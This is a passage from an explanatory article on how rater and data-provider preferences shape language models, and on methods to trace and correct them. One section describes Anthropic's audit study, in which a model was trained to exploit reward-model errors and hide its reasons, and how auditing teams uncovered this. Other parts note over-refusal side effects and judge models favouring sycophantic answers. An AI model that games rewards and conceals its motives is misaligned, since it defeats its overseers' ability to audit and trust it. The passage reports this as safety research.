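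For example, both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also set a 50-word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, while the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time. A test without such instructions would have missed the fault.

The method, from the AI research company Goodfire, works in four steps:

1. Take 150 prompts on which the checkpoints behave differently. Run both checkpoints' answers through the SFT model, average its internal activations over each answer, and subtract the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's. The mean of these differences is the probe, a list of numbers v that represents the change in behaviour.
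2. For each preference pair in the training data, calculate the same kind of difference d between the chosen answer and the rejected one.
3. Rank the pairs by their cosine similarity to the probe, v·d / (|v| |d|), which is 1 if the two differences point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Remove the highest-ranked pairs or swap their labels, then repeat DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

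The highest-ranked pairs made sense to a human reader. In one, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the opposite pattern, so the dataset contained contradictory examples.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Removal didn't noticeably affect mathematics or instruction-following, while swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Retraining the model gave Xiao and Aranguri good evidence that these pairs contributed to the fault, which a ranking alone couldn't provide.

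Ranking the whole dataset with the finished probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on training gradients and $500 for a judge model. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts for it, the researchers had both checkpoints answer each of 8,000 requests 100 times with formatting instructions and 100 times without, then used GPT-5-mini to score all 3.2 million answers. A developer who already has good examples of the unwanted behaviour could avoid most of this expense.

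Xiao and Aranguri also tried to trace the behaviour to providers. Twenty models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them to select the chosen ones. Dropping every pair that involved the four models ranked most suspect reduced the behaviour by 84%. But each ranking method produced a different four, so the result doesn't show that any one set of four was solely responsible. Dropping those pairs may also have removed much more data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000. GPT-4o's grading could also be part of the cause, because it determined when a compliant answer was chosen over a refusal.

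The researchers also proposed a way to look for faults without knowing in advance what they are. They compared the changes in a model's answers to ordinary prompts with the differences in its training pairs, then grouped similar ones. One group contained longer greetings, another contained changes in formatting, and two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. They don't claim that this method alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

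### Why did the method fail on sycophancy?

In August 2026, Blank and colleagues applied the same method to Olmo 3's sycophancy. They built a probe from factual questions that the SFT and DPO checkpoints had answered, ranked the preference pairs and removed up to 60,000 of them. Sycophancy hardly changed, even though 60,000 was twice as many pairs as Goodfire had removed and the dataset was smaller.

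The difference probably comes from how each model learned its behaviour from the data. OLMo 2's data contained clear examples of a model accepting a harmful request, so removing them took out much of the training signal. Olmo 3's data contained no clear examples of a model backing down, and the signal seems to have been spread over the 125,000 pairs written by the two Qwen models.

The amount of data left also helps explain the failure. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from the two Qwen models, 65,000 Qwen pairs would have remained, and a random 50,000 Qwen pairs had been enough to more than double the sycophancy rate. Blank and colleagues estimate that a developer could remove more than 70% of the preference data without affecting sycophancy.

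Alternatively, the probe may not have been good at recognising sycophancy. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing the model layer where the probe had the strongest causal effect, but a probe with a strong causal effect can still rank training pairs badly. Changing the writers changed the student's sycophancy, while removing suspicious pairs did not, which is better evidence that the signal was widespread.

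If the leaning remains after the highest-ranked examples are removed, the developer should try replacing all of one provider's data before concluding that the data isn't the source. The preference for Brooks may be another such case.

### How much does access to the training data help?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted a fault in a model so they could check whether auditors found the right cause. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them.

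They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly. Four teams that knew nothing about this training investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Result | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Found the cause | 1.5 hours |
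| 2 | Model weights and training data | Found the cause | 31 hours |
| 3 | Training data; only questioned the model | Found the cause | 10 hours |
| 4 | Could only question the model | Did not find the cause | More than 70 hours |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders to find features inside the model that led them to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as if it were private notes and let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. But the team found the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person's name, a shortcut that probably wouldn't work in a real audit.

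The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is the most useful, because neither examined the model's weights. Team 4 noticed many odd habits but couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each one directly. With the training data, it could have seen that the examples didn't demonstrate some of these habits. Still, the teams differed in size and experience, and four teams are too few to measure how much data access helps.

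Outside auditors are usually in Team 4's position. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discloses that workers from data platforms select preferred answers and that other models generated some of the training data. Its description of the training doesn't name the platforms or those models. An outsider who found a leaning in Fable 5.1 could report it to Anthropic, but couldn't retrain the model with one platform's work left out.

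Even with the data, most audits would probably be harder than this one. The invented documents were only 0.01% of the pretraining sample, about 450 out of 4.5 million, but they stated the supposed errors in plain language, so a team that knew to search for "reward model" could read the explanation. Marks and colleagues warn that some of these techniques may work less well when a behaviour comes from many weak influences, as sycophancy seems to in Olmo 3.

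## What reduces the leakage, and which preferences should go?

A developer who has traced a model's leaning to its source may still want to keep that leaning. Raters who favour accurate answers are also expressing a preference, and the developer hired them to apply it. Whether a preference should go depends on what the raters were hired to do.

### What are raters for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters. In the *extension* model, raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, so the developer can overrule them at will. InstructGPT's developers took roughly this view. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing raters.

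In the *evidence* model, raters know something the developer doesn't, such as whether a drug dose is correct or what the public finds offensive. Anthropic's researchers let the HH-RLHF raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, partly in the hope that a varied crowd would judge well.

In the *authority* model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions. A lone contractor has no such right, but a randomly chosen, representative group might.

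Suppose 70% of raters like praise for free markets, or most of them favour the brand Brooks. Coyne doesn't discuss brands, but the same reasoning applies to them.

| Role of the raters | Leaning towards free markets | Leaning towards Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Remove it unless the developer shares it | Remove it unless the developer wants it |
| Evidence about facts | Remove whatever reflects values, not facts | Keep it as far as the raters know about shoes |
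| Evidence about public opinion | Adjust it to match the public's actual views | Keep it only if the question is what shoppers like |
| Authority | Keep it if a representative panel decided on it | Keep it on the same condition |

If a developer agrees to follow a panel, the panel's preferences wouldn't count as leakage, because the developer asked for them. The same preferences would count if they came from whoever happened to sign up for rating work.

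Coyne recommends choosing the role to suit the question. The developer should largely decide tone, because it owns the product and has a reputation to protect. Authority suits political controversies, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That example is a little uncomfortable because a panel could vote to withhold a plain fact, though Coyne allows that the panel's discretion may have limits. Evidence seems the best fit for brands, because someone who asks for a good running shoe wants to know about shoes, not about the developer's taste or the result of a vote.

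Using several roles means running several rating processes, which costs more, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh their results against each other. Mixing the roles in one process can be worse. A developer who dismisses raters for disagreeing with the company can't then present the result as the public's choice. Coyne warns that this can make the raters seem responsible for harm when the developer is.

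### Correcting for a bias that raters share

Once a developer has decided that a preference should go, they can swap the labels on the worst pairs, as in the LMArena experiment. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, leave the labels alone and change how the model learns from them. Their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, uses the formula from the free-market example, in which rater i adds bᵢ to the score of any answer with the feature f. It works as follows:

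1. The developer names a feature and marks which answers have it.
2. Each rater gets an adjustable number bᵢ, which starts at zero. If the data doesn't record who gave each label, all raters share one b.
3. Training adjusts the model and these numbers together to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The numbers have a much higher learning rate, so they absorb most of the shared preference before the model does.
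4. The developer discards the numbers and keeps the model.

For each pair, training minimises

−log σ( u + bᵢ × [ f(chosen) − f(rejected) ] )

where u is β times the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one since the reference checkpoint. Setting every bᵢ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

If raters all have a bias of 1 and compare two equally good answers, only one of which has the feature, they pick the answer with the feature 73.1% of the time. At the start of training, DPO gives every choice a weight of 0.5, so the net push towards the feature is 0.5 × (0.731 − 0.269), or 0.231. Once b reaches 1, a choice that agrees with the bias has a weight of 0.269, and a choice against it has a weight of 0.731. The pushes towards and away from the feature are then 0.731 × 0.269 and 0.269 × 0.731, so they cancel.

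The votes can't show whether raters favor the feature because it makes answers better or because they are biased. If answers with the feature really were better by 1, unbiased raters would vote the same way. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, given enough overlap in what raters judged, the votes determine how the raters' biases differ from one another but not their average level. By default, the method keeps the model's use of the feature close to where it was before preference training. A developer can choose another target but can't derive it from the data.

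### How well does BA-DPO work?

The first test used planted biases. Ferrara and colleagues signed answers from a public dataset with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white Americans. Sixty simulated raters then judged pairs of these answers. On average they favoured women's names and Black-associated names by about 1 in log-odds, although one group of 20 leaned against Black-associated names. The table shows how much probability the trained models gave to the favoured names. The version of BA-DPO used here has one b per feature for all raters.

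| Model and favoured names | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, women's names | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Black-associated names | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, women's names | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black-associated names | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO caused. Estimating a separate bias for each rater produced almost the same models, so the correction doesn't need raters' identities. The separate estimates correlated closely with the planted biases (0.95 and 0.98), so they could help a developer find the most biased raters. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

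This was an easy case, because the simulated raters followed the formula that BA-DPO assumes. The second test used real raters from MultiPref. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters preferred the longer one 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase.

Removing half of the extra tokens may be enough, since a longer answer is sometimes better. To check, the researchers compared how well each model predicted raters' choices between answers that differed in length and between answers that didn't. After DPO, the small model was 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that differed, which suggests it had learned the preference for length. After BA-DPO, the difference was 2 points or less. A rival method that penalises length directly removed more of the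 extra tokens, but its models began to favour short answers.

BA-DPO needs no second language model, and the corrected models stayed at least as close to the reference model as the DPO models did. Their quality scores were also about as high wherever the researchers could separate quality from the feature, though all the scores came from one reward model.

The developer has to name every important bias. When the researchers declared only the gender of the names, the model still gave 98.6% of its probability to Black-associated names, and the method removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names.

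The correction also affects only pairs whose answers differ in the named feature. Olmo 3's preference data contains hardly any brand recommendations, so naming "recommends Brooks" as the feature would change almost nothing, even though DPO on that data moved the model towards such brands.

Another experiment in the same paper might suit that problem better. Ferrara and colleagues had a model that DPO had already biased answer 3,000 new prompts, then copied its signed answers and changed only the name. Each pair appeared twice, with each version marked once as chosen, so the labels favoured neither name. A fixed value of b then pushed the model towards an even split. Without any ratings, this reduced the share of women's names from 96% to 50% and the share of Black-associated names from 99% to 47%, averaged over three runs. The calculated value of b at first reached only about 75%, so they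 had to calibrate it. Brands would be harder to swap than signatures, because the reasons for a recommendation usually have to change along with the name.

### Teaching a reward model with rewritten answers

Developers who use a reward model can try to correct it before using it to train other models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this for five habits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

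Measuring each habit required pairs of answers that differed in little else. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the habit, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, helps cancel out side effects of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs for each habit, with three judgments per pair.

*Skew* is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the exaggerated version. *Miscalibration* is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of people. Suppose the majority prefers the version with more jargon in 40 of 100 pairs, and the reward model prefers it in 60. The skew is 60%. Miscalibration could be as low as 20%, if the model also prefers jargon in all 40 of those pairs, or as high as 100%, if it prefers jargon only in the 60 pairs where the majority doesn't.

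Four reward models trained on the same public data had an average miscalibration of 39.4%. The data may be part of the cause, since raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair used one.

The correction, called counterfactual data augmentation, starts with ordinary preference pairs in which neither answer shows the habit. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add the habit, for example by filling the answer with jargon, and the chosen answer stays unchanged. The reward model then trains on these new pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

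Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected them. A developer should therefore measure people's preferences before deciding that a habit needs correcting.

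The method might also train the reward model to penalize GPT-4o's style, a possible side effect that Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't isolate. In every new pair, GPT-4o has rewritten the rejected answer but not the chosen one, and Olmo 3's sycophancy shows that a model can learn unintended things from a consistent contrast between two writers. Rewriting both answers would reduce this risk but require about twice as much rewriting.

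### Can fixing one bias make another worse?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that penalizing long answers can make a model more confident but less accurate. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy. Training without the penalty affected neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

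A likely reason is that expressing doubt adds words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they used the direct length penalty at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown formatting rose above DPO's level.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias to another feature. The trained model writes different answers from those in the test set, and the new bias may appear only in the model's own answers. A developer therefore has to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among a model's answers, and then measure several other features. Even a thorough test can miss a bias in a feature that nobody thought to measure. None of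 the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed was reported in enough detail to rule out such a shift.

### Changing who supplies the feedback

Changing the mix of providers can weaken leanings that nobody has named. The available choices cost different amounts and leave different leanings in place.

| Choice | Main cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Broader panel of raters | Recruitment, and collecting personal data | Leanings common to the whole public |
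| Separate models of rater groups | More training, with less data for each group | Leanings that every group shares |
| Clearer guidelines | Staff time to write and update them | Whatever the guidelines don't cover |
| Several unrelated judges or teachers | More model use; some may be less capable | Leanings that the models share |
| Limit on each provider's share | Less data from the best provider | Leanings that the providers share |

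The best evidence for a broader panel comes from Sana, Wu and Wells's *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). They drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, roughly matching US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's 5,737 preference pairs and another on all 57,750 pairs. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model won 61.8% of the comparisons, despite having a tenth of the data.

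Sana and colleagues also kept all the raters but gave more weight to those more likely to be chosen for such a panel. The resulting model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. In theory, the weighting gives the average result of many possible panels, so the much larger gain from the panel may be partly due to the particular one they drew. The test also measured agreement with the public's principles, which doesn't show that any particular political leaning became weaker.

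Such panels are expensive. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the Community Alignment dataset used 3,603 raters in five countries, at rates of $28 to $90 an hour. One hour from each rater would cost between about $100,000 and $324,000.

A demographically balanced panel can still share preferences. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose between two ways of acting in everyday scenarios. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given trait. Rebalancing the panel on those characteristics would have done little to change its shared preferences, whether or not a developer wanted them.

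Modelling groups of raters separately has the same weakness. Ferrara and colleagues tried a method that sorts raters into types and trains a model for each. It put at least 54 of the 60 simulated raters into one type and took five times as many training steps as other methods. It removed only 9% of the small model's shift towards women's names, but 61% of the shift towards Black-associated names, on which the raters disagreed. Modelling groups separately is more useful when they want different things and the developer needs to decide how much each should count.

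Clearer guidelines are probably the cheapest first step. Coyne points out that raters told only to check whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, public standards or their own views, so their labels mix all three. Guidelines can tell them which to use, but clear definitions don't produce agreement on their own. Ali and colleagues defined each quality for their raters, who still gave differing scores in 85% of cases. Coyne calls for more research on how instructions change raters' judgments.

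Limiting each provider's share has a more predictable effect, at least in theory. The vendor whose raters chose a certain brand 58% of the time would multiply the brand's odds by about 25 at the DPO optimum with β = 0.1 if it supplied all the relevant pairs. If it supplied half of them and all other vendors were neutral, the overall preference would be 54% and the factor would be 5. If it supplied a fifth, they would be 51.6% and 1.9. The limit has to apply within each subject, not just to the whole dataset. Sana's team applied a related limit by counting each panel member equally, however many pairs that person had judged, but they didn't test its effect separately.

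Mixing teachers with different biases weakens their hidden preferences. Using judges from unrelated model families should also help reduce quirks specific to one model. Neither method helps much with preferences that most language models share.

### What happens when a judge replaces the raters?

Using a judge model instead of people replaces the people's preferences with the model's. Bharadwaj's team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Because all three models shared this preference despite coming from different companies, combining their votes would probably preserve most of it. These models are older, so a developer would need to repeat the test on current ones.

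A judge can also agree with some groups more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation decisions with those of human raters. On three of four datasets, the models agreed most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On the fourth, the pattern depended on the model. A developer who replaced a mixed panel of people with one of these judges could give some groups more influence without meaning to.

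Written principles give the developer more control over a judge, but they don't fully determine how the judge applies them. As Coyne notes, the developer chooses the wording, but how the judge interprets a word like "harmful" depends largely on its pretraining data.
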